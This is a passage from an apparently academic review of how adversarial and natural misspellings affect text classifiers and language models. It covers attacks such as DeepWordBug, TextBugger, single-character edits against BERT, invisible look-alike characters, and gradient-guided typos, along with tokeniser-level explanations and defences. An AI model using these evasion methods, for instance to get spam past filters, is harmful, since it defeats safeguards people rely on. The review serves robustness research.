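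The evidence that these edits are valid is much better for TextBugger than for DeepWordBug. Li and colleagues collected 3,177 judgements from 297 crowdworkers, who correctly labelled 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. Gao and colleagues report no such test. An Amazon review averages 83 words, so 30 edits can misspell more than a third of it, sometimes at the beginning of words, where Rayner and colleagues found that errors hinder readers most. One of Gao and colleagues' altered emails contains the phrase "east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage". *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival attack, casts doubt on TextBugger as well. It reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average in its tests, and it calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimation. Li and colleagues report changing only a few per cent. These figures are too far apart to describe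 the same attack on similar texts, so the low ones may hold only for Li and colleagues' data and settings.

Some of the edits also transfer, so they fool models other than the one they were found on. Li and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool their LSTM, then gave them to two other models and five outside systems, where the success rate was between 23% and 29%. An attacker who can't query a service often enough to run the search may still fool it with about one altered review in four.

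### One chosen edit against BERT

DeepWordBug and TextBugger may change a dozen words or more, while Pruthi and colleagues allowed changes to only one or two characters per sentence. Their attacker can swap two adjacent letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It can't change the first or last letter of a word, and it can't change very common words or words of fewer than four letters, so it can't turn "not" into "now".

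For a single edit, the attacker doesn't rank words or use gradients but tries every permitted edit until one flips the label, so the resulting accuracy is a true worst case. For two edits, the attacker keeps the single edit that leaves the classifier least confident, then tries every permitted edit on the remaining words. This shortcut can miss pairs of edits that flip the label only in combination, so the true two-edit accuracy may be lower than reported.

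On the sentence version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% without edits to 45.8% with a single-character edit and 24.6% with two. So for about half of the reviews that BERT classified correctly, at least one single-character edit made it wrong. Its accuracy with two edits is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The edits seem to preserve the sentiment in nearly all cases. When people checked 50 altered reviews that BERT had misclassified, they read the original sentiment in 48, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

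BERT did worse under attack than a much weaker model, an LSTM that looks up whole words. That LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% under one edit and 40.2% under two. The accuracy of an LSTM that reads only characters fell from 70.3% to 32.6% and 14.0%. These results are surprising at first, because a model that processes parts of words should get some information from "beuatiful", while a model that looks up whole words gets none.

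Pruthi and colleagues attribute the result to how many different inputs an attacker can give the model. "Beautiful" allows 6 swaps of inner letters, 7 drops and about 200 insertions. The dictionary model maps nearly all of these to the same unknown symbol, so the attacker effectively has one edit per word. BERT can receive a different sequence of word pieces for each misspelling, and the attacker needs only one that changes the prediction. BERT's accuracy under one edit fits this explanation. It was 64.1% when the attacker could only swap letters, 59.2% with drops, 54.3% with keyboard errors and 46.2% with insertions, which produce the most variants.

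Even this trial of every allowed edit may have understated the problem, because the rules about first letters and short words exclude many edits. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) compares the attack with a newer one, Charmer. In one comparison, Charmer succeeded on 97% of texts with an average of 1.6 edits, while the older attack succeeded on 62% with an average of 1.2.

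### Correcting the words before the classifier reads them

A spelling corrector is the obvious remedy. Gao and colleagues ran one over news items that DeepWordBug had altered. For items with one inserted letter in each chosen word, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 82.1%, close to the original 88.5%. But when the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, the corrector raised accuracy only to 33.7%. The test also favored the corrector, because the attacker had chosen the edits without the corrector in place.

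Pruthi and colleagues built a word recogniser to correct misspellings before the text reaches the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter, and a count of the letters in between that ignores their order, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. An LSTM processes these representations in both directions along the sentence and uses the neighbouring words to help predict each intended word from a list of 10,000. The researchers trained it to restore words they had misspelled in film reviews.

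Some words are not on the list, and the recogniser then needs a fallback. Pruthi and colleagues tried three:

- Pass-through hands the word on as typed, misspelling included.
- The background option consults a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words from IMDB reviews.
- The neutral option puts "a" in place of the word, since "a" is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.

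The table compares them with After the Deadline, an open-source spelling corrector. The second column gives the share of words that came out wrong when every eligible word contained an error.

| In front of BERT | Words wrong | No edit | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
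| Recogniser, background | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral option protects BERT best, although the background option gets many more words right. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what they call sensitivity. To measure it, they apply every permitted edit to one word of a sentence and divide the number of different inputs that reach the classifier by the number of edits. For insertions, sensitivity averaged 19.2% with pass-through, 1.3% with the background option and 0.8% with the neutral option. If a word allows 200 insertions, BERT receives about 38 different inputs with pass-through and fewer than two with the neutral option.

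A hypothetical example shows why this limits an attacker. Suppose "wonderful" has 200 misspellings, and the recogniser restores 160 of them and fails on 40. With pass-through, all 40 reach BERT in different forms. If each has an independent 3% chance of flipping the label, the attacker has about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. With the neutral option, all 40 become "a", so the attacker has only one altered input to try. Losing the word may well be more harmful than one particular misspelling, but even if it flips the label 20% of the time, the attacker's chance of success is still much lower than with pass-through.

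The recogniser ignores the order of a word's inner letters, so swapping them can't change its output. With the neutral option, BERT scored 88.3% both with and without such an attack. Certified guarantees, covered in *Training, redesign and guarantees*, extend this kind of protection to wider sets of edits.

When nobody is attacking, the neutral option lowers BERT's accuracy on sentiment by two points. On 200 examples of another task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, it lowered accuracy from 89% to 84% because it overwrote correctly spelled names. Pass-through did not lower accuracy on those examples, and under two edits it scored 81.5%, just behind the neutral option's 82.5%. It may be the better choice for text full of names.

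### Edits that no reader can see

The least visible edits leave the text looking the same. Computers store each character as a number, and different numbers can produce the same shape on the screen, as with the Latin and the Cyrillic "a". In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used such look-alikes, along with zero-width characters, codes that reverse the display order and codes that delete a neighbouring character. Against a classifier that sorts text into six emotions, five edits produced the attacker's chosen label in up to 79.2% of attempts. The six target labels include the correct one, so some of these successes needed no edit. Zero-width characters had no effect on this model, perhaps because it discards them before reading. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) had already found performance drops of up to 82% from characters that resemble the originals, with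 little or no effect on people. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) confirmed that look-alike and zero-width characters survive transmission by text message, so these edits can also be used outside the laboratory. They almost certainly preserve the correct label, because the reader sees the same text. But they reveal less about reading than misspellings do, because they exploit a mismatch between the stored characters and what appears on the screen. When Boucher and colleagues tested a defence on a translation system, turning the text into an image and reading it back with character recognition stopped every attack except some of those with look-alikes.

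### From a flipped label to a claim about reading

It is tempting to conclude from all this that the classifiers do not read words as people do. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. For many reviews, some one-letter edit flips the classifier's label.
2. People give the edited review the same label as the original.
3. A system that read words as people do would give it the same label too.
4. Therefore the classifier does not read words as people do.

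The first premise holds for the models tested. The second must hold for an edit to be valid. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) warns that it may fail when people can perceive the noise, but in their reader studies, Pruthi and colleagues and Li and colleagues found people's judgements almost unchanged.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. The attackers searched for edits that mislead the classifier, then showed those edits to people, who saw ordinary misspellings. Nobody searched through a thousand edits for the one most likely to mislead a person. A fair comparison would run both searches, and people would surely fail now and then. But it is hard to believe that changing one inner letter could reverse a person's verdict on half of all reviews.

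The results with the recogniser are evidence against the idea that the classifier fails mainly because it reads words well enough but weighs them badly, so that any disturbance can change a close decision. When the recogniser restored the words before BERT saw them, one edit lowered accuracy by 13 points instead of 45, although BERT still had to weigh the words. Some of that gain comes from giving the attacker fewer distinct inputs rather than from correcting the spelling, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the drop is due to misreading and how much to poor weighing.

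A classifier that looks up whole words doesn't receive their spelling, so it can't detect that "beuatiful" resembles "beautiful". The network in *HotFlip* reads individual characters, but it still placed "loral", a misspelling of "local", nearest to "moral" and "coral". The five closest words did not include "local".

The most common objection is that a worst-case search reveals little about ordinary typing, and the random edits in the earlier table did little harm. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) adds that researchers based the usual machine-made misspellings on known weaknesses of models rather than on observations of what people write, so these misspellings are useful only in adversarial settings.

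This objection is sound against the claim that the classifier will often fail on carelessly typed reviews, which the published attacks do not support. They do support the narrower conclusion that these classifiers fail to recover words that people recover easily, and anyone trying to get past a spam filter can exploit that failure on purpose. Later language models vary in how well they recover such words. *Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) tested how well they restore words altered by nine such attacks. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 did as well as people or better, while the open models Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon did worse, especially on look-alike characters.

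## Why a misspelled word disrupts a language model

Moffett and Dhingra found that GPT-4 can restore misspelled words about as well as people can. Yet misspellings still lower the scores of models of that generation and later ones. The model may fail to work out which word the writer meant, or it may recover the word too late or too weakly for the rest of the computation to use it. One way to test this is to have the model first rewrite the text with the errors corrected, which should raise its scores if it can recover the words, but not otherwise.

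### From one token to several

Older classifiers replaced most misspellings with an unknown-word symbol, and a few later tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, still use it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a Turkish example in which the symbol replaces the correct spelling. The tokeniser of multilingual BERT has no pieces for "ineğin", a form of the word for "cow", so it outputs the unknown symbol, but it splits the misspelling "inekin" into two ordinary pieces.

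Most language models now use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The procedure for building the tokeniser starts with a large body of text cut into bytes (an English letter is one byte). It finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, merges it into a new token, and repeats. To split a new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order.

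Suppose the merges that matter here are, in order, o+r, d+o, c+t, r+o, do+ct and doct+or. In "doctor" they produce "or", "do" and "ct", then "doct", and finally the whole word as one token. In "doctro" no "o" comes directly before an "r", so the last merge has no "or" to work with, and the word stays in two pieces, "doct" and "ro". This list of merges is invented, but GPT-4o's tokeniser produces the same split. Altıntaş and colleagues list the results for several tokenisers:

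| Tokeniser | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 (bytes) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

Fragmentation is the splitting of a misspelled word into more, and rarer, tokens. It matters because the model looks up a separate learned vector for each token, and the vectors for "doct" and "ro" need not resemble the one for "doctor". Counting tokens can understate the change. The Comma tokeniser, for example, uses two tokens for either spelling, but they are different tokens. A common misspelling may not be fragmented at all, since a tokeniser built from web pages full of "teh" may well have a single token for it.

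*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measures the disturbance by counting the tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the clean token sequence into the noisy one, then dividing by the length of the clean sequence. With the GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama tokenisers, a noise rate of 0.1 gave 0.11 for edits to whole words and 0.66 to 0.71 for edits to characters. Part of that gap probably arises because altering one character in ten affects far more than one word in ten. In *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), reordered letters lengthened the token sequence slightly more than other typing noise did.

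### Fragments of correctly spelled words

A misspelling changes both the letters and the tokens, so a drop in accuracy could come from either. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of tokens alone by giving models correctly spelled text split in unusual ways, for example "cat" as "c" and "at". Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the text was split randomly and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, splitting the text into characters lowered Llama's accuracy from 82% to 66%.

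Splitting words into unusual fragments therefore does some harm by itself, but surprisingly little given that the models had trained almost entirely on the normal splits. The models also seem to treat fragmented words as misspellings. Before instruction training, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 responded to prompts split into single characters with garbled text, such as "Yoou" and "haviin", as if imitating a careless writer.

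Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for whole words inside three models that had received them letter by letter. At each layer of a model, the researchers compared every character's vector with the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary and kept the five best matches. Their recovery score is the share of the original tokens found among these matches. At their best layers, Gemma-2-9B scored about 96%, Qwen2.5-7B between 51% and 55%, and Llama-3.2-3B between 56% and 71%.

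Yang and colleagues tested whether the models use these recovered words by removing the part of the characters' vectors that pointed in the word's direction. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from an early layer onwards but hardly at all when they started late, so the models do rely on the recovered words early in their processing.

The overall recovery score poorly predicts which model loses the least accuracy. On a set of easy science questions, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% of the words and lost 36 points of accuracy, while Qwen recovered 54% and lost 2 points. Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest after the stage where they would have helped, which fits the explanation that a model recovers a word too late to use it. But every word in this experiment was spelled correctly, and a misspelling such as "doctro" also requires the model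 to correct the error.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared unusual splits with typos. They measured how far each change moved the vector of a prompt's last token in OLMo-2-7B at different points in its pretraining. For both kinds of change, the average shift converged in every layer except the last, where it grew. With unusual splits, the shifts became much smaller during training but did not vanish. A model can therefore learn much of its tolerance of unusual splits without being trained specifically for it.

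### Misspelled words in reasoning tasks

In a paper that appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured how misspellings affect accuracy. They used yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physical problems with two possible solutions (PIQA), texts with four possible continuations (HellaSwag), and GSM8K. A program picked 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words at random and, in each, either replaced one character with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapped it with the character next to it. For comparison, another set of edits inserted fillers such as "um" without changing the spelling.

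Four open models answered 1,000 questions from each collection, in tests repeated with three random seeds. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 answered only 100 from each, and GPT-5.4 did so twice, with its reasoning mode off and on. The table gives accuracy with 10% of the words misspelled.

| Model | All tasks, clean | Keyboard | Swaps | GSM8K, clean | Keyboard | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% |
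| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% | 85% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% | 96% | 87% | 73% |

Fillers never lowered an open model's accuracy by more than two points at this rate. With 30% of the words misspelled, the open models' average accuracy over the four tasks fell from 74% to about 38%, and on PIQA they did no better than guessing. Rayner and colleagues' students coped well with swapped letters in 40% of the words. They answered different questions from the models, but it seems very unlikely that one wrong letter in every third word would have reduced them to guessing.

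Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points with reasoning mode on and 9.3 points with it off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, perhaps because an early misreading affects the later steps. The evidence for this is weak. With 100 questions per task, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the four sets of answers behind the comparison were independent, the difference between the two average drops would be only about one and a half standard errors. The effect of reasoning also varied by task. With reasoning on, the loss from keyboard errors rose from 6 points to 23 on HellaSwag but fell from 16 to 8 on PIQA.

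Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's direct answers with its answers to prompts that asked for intermediate steps. On GSM8K, the steps raised accuracy from 42% to 90% on clean problems and from 40% to 70% on problems with swapped letters. The steps helped on both, but they widened the gap between clean and misspelled problems from 2 to 20 percentage points.

### Does fragmentation cause the errors?

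Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call attention diversion. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each token's vector draws on the vectors of the others. On their account, a misspelling keeps the meaning but splits the word into fragments, which attract attention that should go to the evidence. This fragmentation, rather than the greater length of the prompt, therefore causes the wrong answers. Repairing only the tokens or only the attention does not help, because fragmentation damages both.

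Misspellings split words into fragments that attract attention. When 30% of words contained swapped letters, the fragments received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B but only 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. In one GSM8K problem, keyboard errors increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63, the fragments received 67% of the attention, and Llama's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4. But the amount of diverted attention does not predict how much accuracy a model loses. Misspellings divert less of Llama's attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, yet they reduce its accuracy far more on GSM8K.

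To test whether prompt length explains the loss of accuracy, Zhu and colleagues padded 500 clean GSM8K problems with neutral words until they had as many tokens as the misspelled versions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 69.4% on the original problems, 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with keyboard errors and 68.2% with swaps. Keyboard errors did 2 points worse than padding, which is within sampling error, and swaps did 2 points better, so the two kinds of misspelling average the same accuracy as padding. The fillers, which added as many tokens but barely lowered accuracy, are better evidence than this control that length is harmless.

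The losses in the same control are much smaller than in the main results, which is a larger problem. All figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with 10% of words misspelled.

| Experiment | Problems | Clean | Keyboard | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 1,000 | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Length control | 500 | 69.4% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Replacing token vectors | 100 | 80% | 42% | – |
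| Repair attempts | 100 | 81% | 65% | 67% |

Misspellings lower this model's score throughout the paper, but the size of the drop varies widely between experiments. Keyboard errors lowered it by 5, 16, 18 or 38 points. Swaps lowered it by 1 to 28 points, and by 34 in a further experiment that restored attention. With samples of 100, chance could easily explain a difference of several points, but not one of 30. The repair experiments also used different subsets and prompt templates from the others, and these choices may affect the score as much as the misspellings do.

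Zhu and colleagues also ran a regression on 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly, to estimate how the odds of a wrong answer after misspelling change with fragmentation. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds by 1.93, which would raise a 30% chance of error to about 45%. When the regression also included the change in token count, the factor rose to 2.84, so length does not explain the association. The misspellings themselves still could, because the cases mix all four noise rates, and a text with 30% of its words misspelled has both more fragments and more damaged words than a text with 5%.

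A stronger test needs edits that fragment words to different degrees. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B texts with the homophone errors that speech recognition makes and the character confusions that scanning software makes. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens divided by the number of tokens in the clean text, and each accuracy figure comes from 100 GSM8K problems.

| Edit | Rate | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
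|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 95% |
| Homophones | 20% | 0 | 94% |
| Keyboard errors | 10% | 0.035 | 90% |
| Swaps | 10% | 0.048 | 79% |
| Scanning errors | 10% | 0.061 | 91% |
| Scanning errors | 20% | 0.154 | 93% |

Scanning errors fragmented the text three times as much as swaps did but lowered the score by only 2 points, compared with 16 for swaps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation is necessary for the damage but not sufficient, because the pieces must also be unfamiliar to the model. That may be right, but it is much weaker than the claim that fragmentation drives the loss. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues also fits badly with that claim. Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 points on GSM8K when every word was split into pieces, but it lost 18 to 28 in Zhu and colleagues' main results, where only one word in ten contained an error. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough,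 but something besides fragmentation must contribute to the loss.

### Misspelled numbers

Misspellings lower a model's score partly because some of them change the problem. Zhu and colleagues say their misspellings preserve the meaning, but they mention no rule that exempts numerals, and their analysis counts how often an edit changed one. When an edit changes a number, as when 48 pencils became 84, a model that correctly solves the altered problem counts as wrong.

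In 237 cases where a model had solved the clean problem, swaps led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they changed a numeral and 33% of the time when they did not. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that misspellings do most harm when they damage evidence that the rest of the text cannot replace. But if nothing in the text reveals the original number, the edit is invalid because it changes the problem. The 77% therefore includes some correct answers to altered problems, and their share is unknown unless the outputs are marked against the altered numbers.

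The two rates allow a rough estimate of how many failures come from damaged numerals. If swaps hit a numeral in 30 problems out of 100, those 30 would produce about 23 wrong answers, and so would the other 70. Zhu and colleagues believe that damaged numerals account for most of the failures, which would require more than 30% of problems to have one. This is plausible, because a problem with four numerals, each with a one-in-ten chance of an edit, has a 34% chance of at least one hit.

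The differences between tasks also suggest that swaps can mislead a model by altering numbers. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 lost more from keyboard errors than from swaps on BoolQ, PIQA and HellaSwag, but on GSM8K it lost 4 points from keyboard errors and 15 from swaps. GPT-4o's losses on GSM8K were 4 and 18 points. Swapped digits usually form another plausible number, whereas a keyboard error may put a letter in a number, which makes the mistake easy to spot. Altered numbers could also explain why Llama-3.3-70B lost 16 points from swaps on GSM8K and none on BoolQ, even if the familiarity of the fragments played no part.

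Damaged numerals do not explain all of the errors. On PIQA, where exact quantities seldom matter, keyboard errors lowered the scores of the four open models by 14 to 17 points. On GSM8K, 33% of answers went wrong even though every numeral was intact. Some of those answers would have changed after any edit, since even neutral padding lowered Llama's score by 3 points, but the rest suggest that ordinary misspelled words do mislead these models.

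In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues took arithmetic problems that already contained an irrelevant sentence and misspelled words in either the relevant part or the irrelevant sentence. Misspelling the relevant part lowered scores by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for the irrelevant sentence, although the fragments of the misspelled words attracted attention in both cases. This suggests that diverted attention does little harm by itself, and that the harm depends on which words or numbers the model can no longer read.

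### Restoring the tokens and the attention

To separate the two kinds of damage, Zhu and colleagues ran each model on clean and misspelled versions of 100 GSM8K problems, using swaps for the misspellings. After matching up the positions in the two token sequences, they replaced the attention scores, the token vectors, or both in the misspelled run with those from the clean version. The table converts their results into the number of problems out of 100.

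| Model | Lost to swaps | Clean attention | Clean token vectors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Restoring only the clean attention made every model worse, significantly in all but Mistral. Restoring only the clean token vectors produced a significant gain only in Llama. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the loss in three models, but the result for Qwen was too uncertain to interpret. In all four models, restoring both worked significantly better than expected from the two separate effects. Zhu and colleagues infer that attention is useful only when the tokens it selects are intact.

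The inference is reasonable, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the results make it seem. A model given both the clean vectors and the clean attention is processing nearly the original problem, so it should recover. Clean attention alone may do harm only because a network works badly with attention scores computed for a different text. The clean vectors also restore the original numerals along with the original words, so the gain in Llama does not show how much of the damage came from misspelled words.

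The fragments of a misspelled word help the model as well as harm it. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the attention to tokens with unusual vectors, accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. The model evidently uses the fragments to work out the intended word, which is consistent with the recovery that Yang and colleagues observed.

### Repairs that failed

Zhu and colleagues then tried to repair the text before or while the model read it. The first three rows of the table are for Llama-3.1-8B. In the last row, the larger Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the text. Each figure is the change in correct answers out of 100, again converted from their percentages.

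| Repair | BoolQ, keyboard | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning about errors in the prompt | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Model rewrites its own input | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Larger model rewrites the input | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spell-checker's effects are too small to distinguish from chance. When the model rewrote its own input, its score on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13%, far below the 50% that guessing would give on yes-or-no questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the passages. A score that low suggests that many of the outputs were no longer usable answers, in which case we can learn little about spelling from the result.

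On GSM8K with keyboard errors, rewriting recovered 8 of the 16 lost answers, as one would expect if the model can recover some words when asked but does not fully use them while solving the problem. Rewriting recovered none of the 14 answers lost with swaps. The larger model recovered none of about 20 with either kind of error.

A tokeniser always splits the same text in the same way, so fully correcting a word's spelling restores its original tokens, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues argue. When they put back the exact original tokens, accuracy returned to its level on clean text in all four models. A rewrite that fails to restore accuracy must therefore have left errors in the text or introduced new ones. Wrong numerals are the most likely to remain, because a rewriter cannot tell from a phrase like "84 pencils" that the number is wrong.

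One tool looked for damaged words and replaced them with similar words from a dictionary. It detected damaged words fairly well, with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, but restored the right word only 67% to 70% of the time. It did not significantly improve performance in any of eight combinations of model and task. A correctly spelled but wrong word may be worse than an obvious misspelling, because the misspelling at least shows that there is an error.

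### Models that read bytes or characters

If fragmentation is a large part of the trouble, misspellings should disrupt models without a conventional tokeniser less. ByT5 reads bytes and has a vocabulary of only 259 entries, so it receives "doctro" as the letters of "doctor" with the last two swapped. Long sequences of bytes take a lot of computation to process, so later designs group them. The Byte Latent Transformer forms groups according to how predictable the next byte is, and H-Net learns where to place the boundaries. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) cites a scaling study in which the Byte Latent Transformer, at up to 8 billion parameters, matched models that use tokens, so reading bytes need not reduce accuracy on clean text.

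Most of the noise results come from a version of HellaSwag altered in five ways: extra spaces, deleted characters, repeated characters, random capitals and all capitals. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), which introduced H-Net, every byte-level model was more robust to noise than a transformer with a tokeniser that used comparable data and computation. None of them had trained on deliberately noisy text. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports the same advantage over a Llama 3.2 model.

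The benefit is less stable when an existing model is converted to bytes. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), a converted Llama-3.2 3B did better than the original on several kinds of noise after the first stage of training, but lost some of that robustness in the second. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), the new model averaged 29.0% over the clean and altered texts, and a transformer averaged 27.7%. Guessing would score 25%, so neither score is much evidence of how well the models read.

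Of the five alterations, only deleting and repeating characters produce text that resembles misspellings. Capitals and extra spaces can change every token in a sentence without misspelling a word, which favours models that have no tokeniser. The average over all five therefore reflects whether a model uses a tokeniser more than how well it handles typos.

For a more controlled comparison, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, mix of data and starting values, but different tokenisers. They tested the models on simple questions that native speakers had altered, and measured the drop in accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy on the original questions.

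| English errors | ByT5's bytes | Average of 14 tokenisers |
|---|---|---|
| Typos such as "doctro" | 17% | 15% |
| Neighbouring keys | 19% | 18% |
| Deleted characters | 9% | 13% |
| Spelling mistakes | 6% | 14% |

Bytes helped with spelling mistakes, such as wrong vowels and phonetic spellings, but not with typos, which are closest to the errors that Zhu and colleagues studied. The model with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, which splits "doctro" into three pieces, lost only 8% on typos. There are only about 28 English questions per kind of alteration on average, so the 2-point difference on typos amounts to less than one question, and even the advantage on spelling mistakes comes from only a few. A model can also go wrong when a misspelling causes no fragmentation. One of the spelling mistakes, which changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, misled 6 of the 14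 models, although each word was a single token.

Other experiments vary the size of the tokens or the way a model represents them. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) tests a single trained model that can read text in finer or coarser tokens. The model scored 0.125 to 0.154 higher on robustness to typos when it used the finer tokens. Its advantage over a separate model trained only on coarse tokens was just 0.038, so much of the larger gap may be due to the shared model handling coarse tokens poorly.

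*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares two models that share GPT-2's tokeniser, so a typo splits a word into the same fragments in both and lengthens the input by 8% on average. One model looks up a vector for each token in the usual way, and that vector is unrelated to the token's spelling. The other builds the vector from the token's bytes, so similar spellings get similar vectors. The second model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same after a typo 8.2 percentage points more often, though an unchanged prediction is not always correct. Because the fragmentation was the same in both models, the comparison traces part of the disruption to vectors that carry no information about spelling.

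## How much typing errors still cost large language models

Changing how a model represents its tokens would be unnecessary if models simply outgrew their trouble with misspellings. Romanou and colleagues describe this as a common assumption, and they built Brittlebench partly to test it. The argument runs:

1. Large models have met a great deal of misspelled text in training.
2. They have therefore learned to recover the word the writer meant.
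3. A model that recovers the intended words gives the same answer as it would for clean text.
4. Therefore typing errors cost large models almost nothing.

The conclusion concerns average-case noise, not worst-case attacks.

### Chosen typos and GPT-4

An experiment by Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, seemed to confirm the argument. They attacked models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because every question has different wrong answers, the attack tries to make the model give the same response to all of them, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It uses gradients to find the words that most affect the probability of that sentence. It then makes a batch of random typos in those words, runs the model on each version, keeps the version that makes the sentence most probable, and repeats. The typos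 are neighbouring-key presses, doubled letters, dropped letters and added spaces. The score is still the share of questions that the model answers correctly.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems.

| Model | No edits | Four random typos | Four chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% |

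The typos used on Vicuna-33B came from the search on Mistral-7B, so they transferred to a model more than four times as large. Gan and colleagues also gave typos found on Mistral-7B to ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 100 questions from each dataset. With eight edits, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72% to 58% for ChatGPT and from 88% to 81% for GPT-4. GPT-4 lost 4 points on the other two datasets. Gan and colleagues conclude that typos have a negligible effect on models that understand text about as well as people do.

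The search for harmful typos needs gradients, which outsiders cannot get from GPT-4. The typos were therefore chosen to mislead a much smaller model, and the result shows only that they mislead GPT-4 less often. They still raised GPT-4's error rate on GSM8K from 12% to 19%. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with spelling, since the most common edit was an extra space.

### Misspelled text in training

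None of the studies in this section counted the misspellings in a model's training text, so the evidence for the first premise is indirect. If models learn from the errors in their training text, they should handle the typing errors people make better than random ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors. It picks long words more often than short ones and favours letters towards the middle or end of a word. It then replaces a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard used for that language, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters if different hands type them. It doesn't change numbers, whether they are written as digits or words. People judged 15 English sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard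 layout. On average, they found 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural and 4.8 of the others.

Zhao and colleagues compared these two programs with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B on school arithmetic problems.

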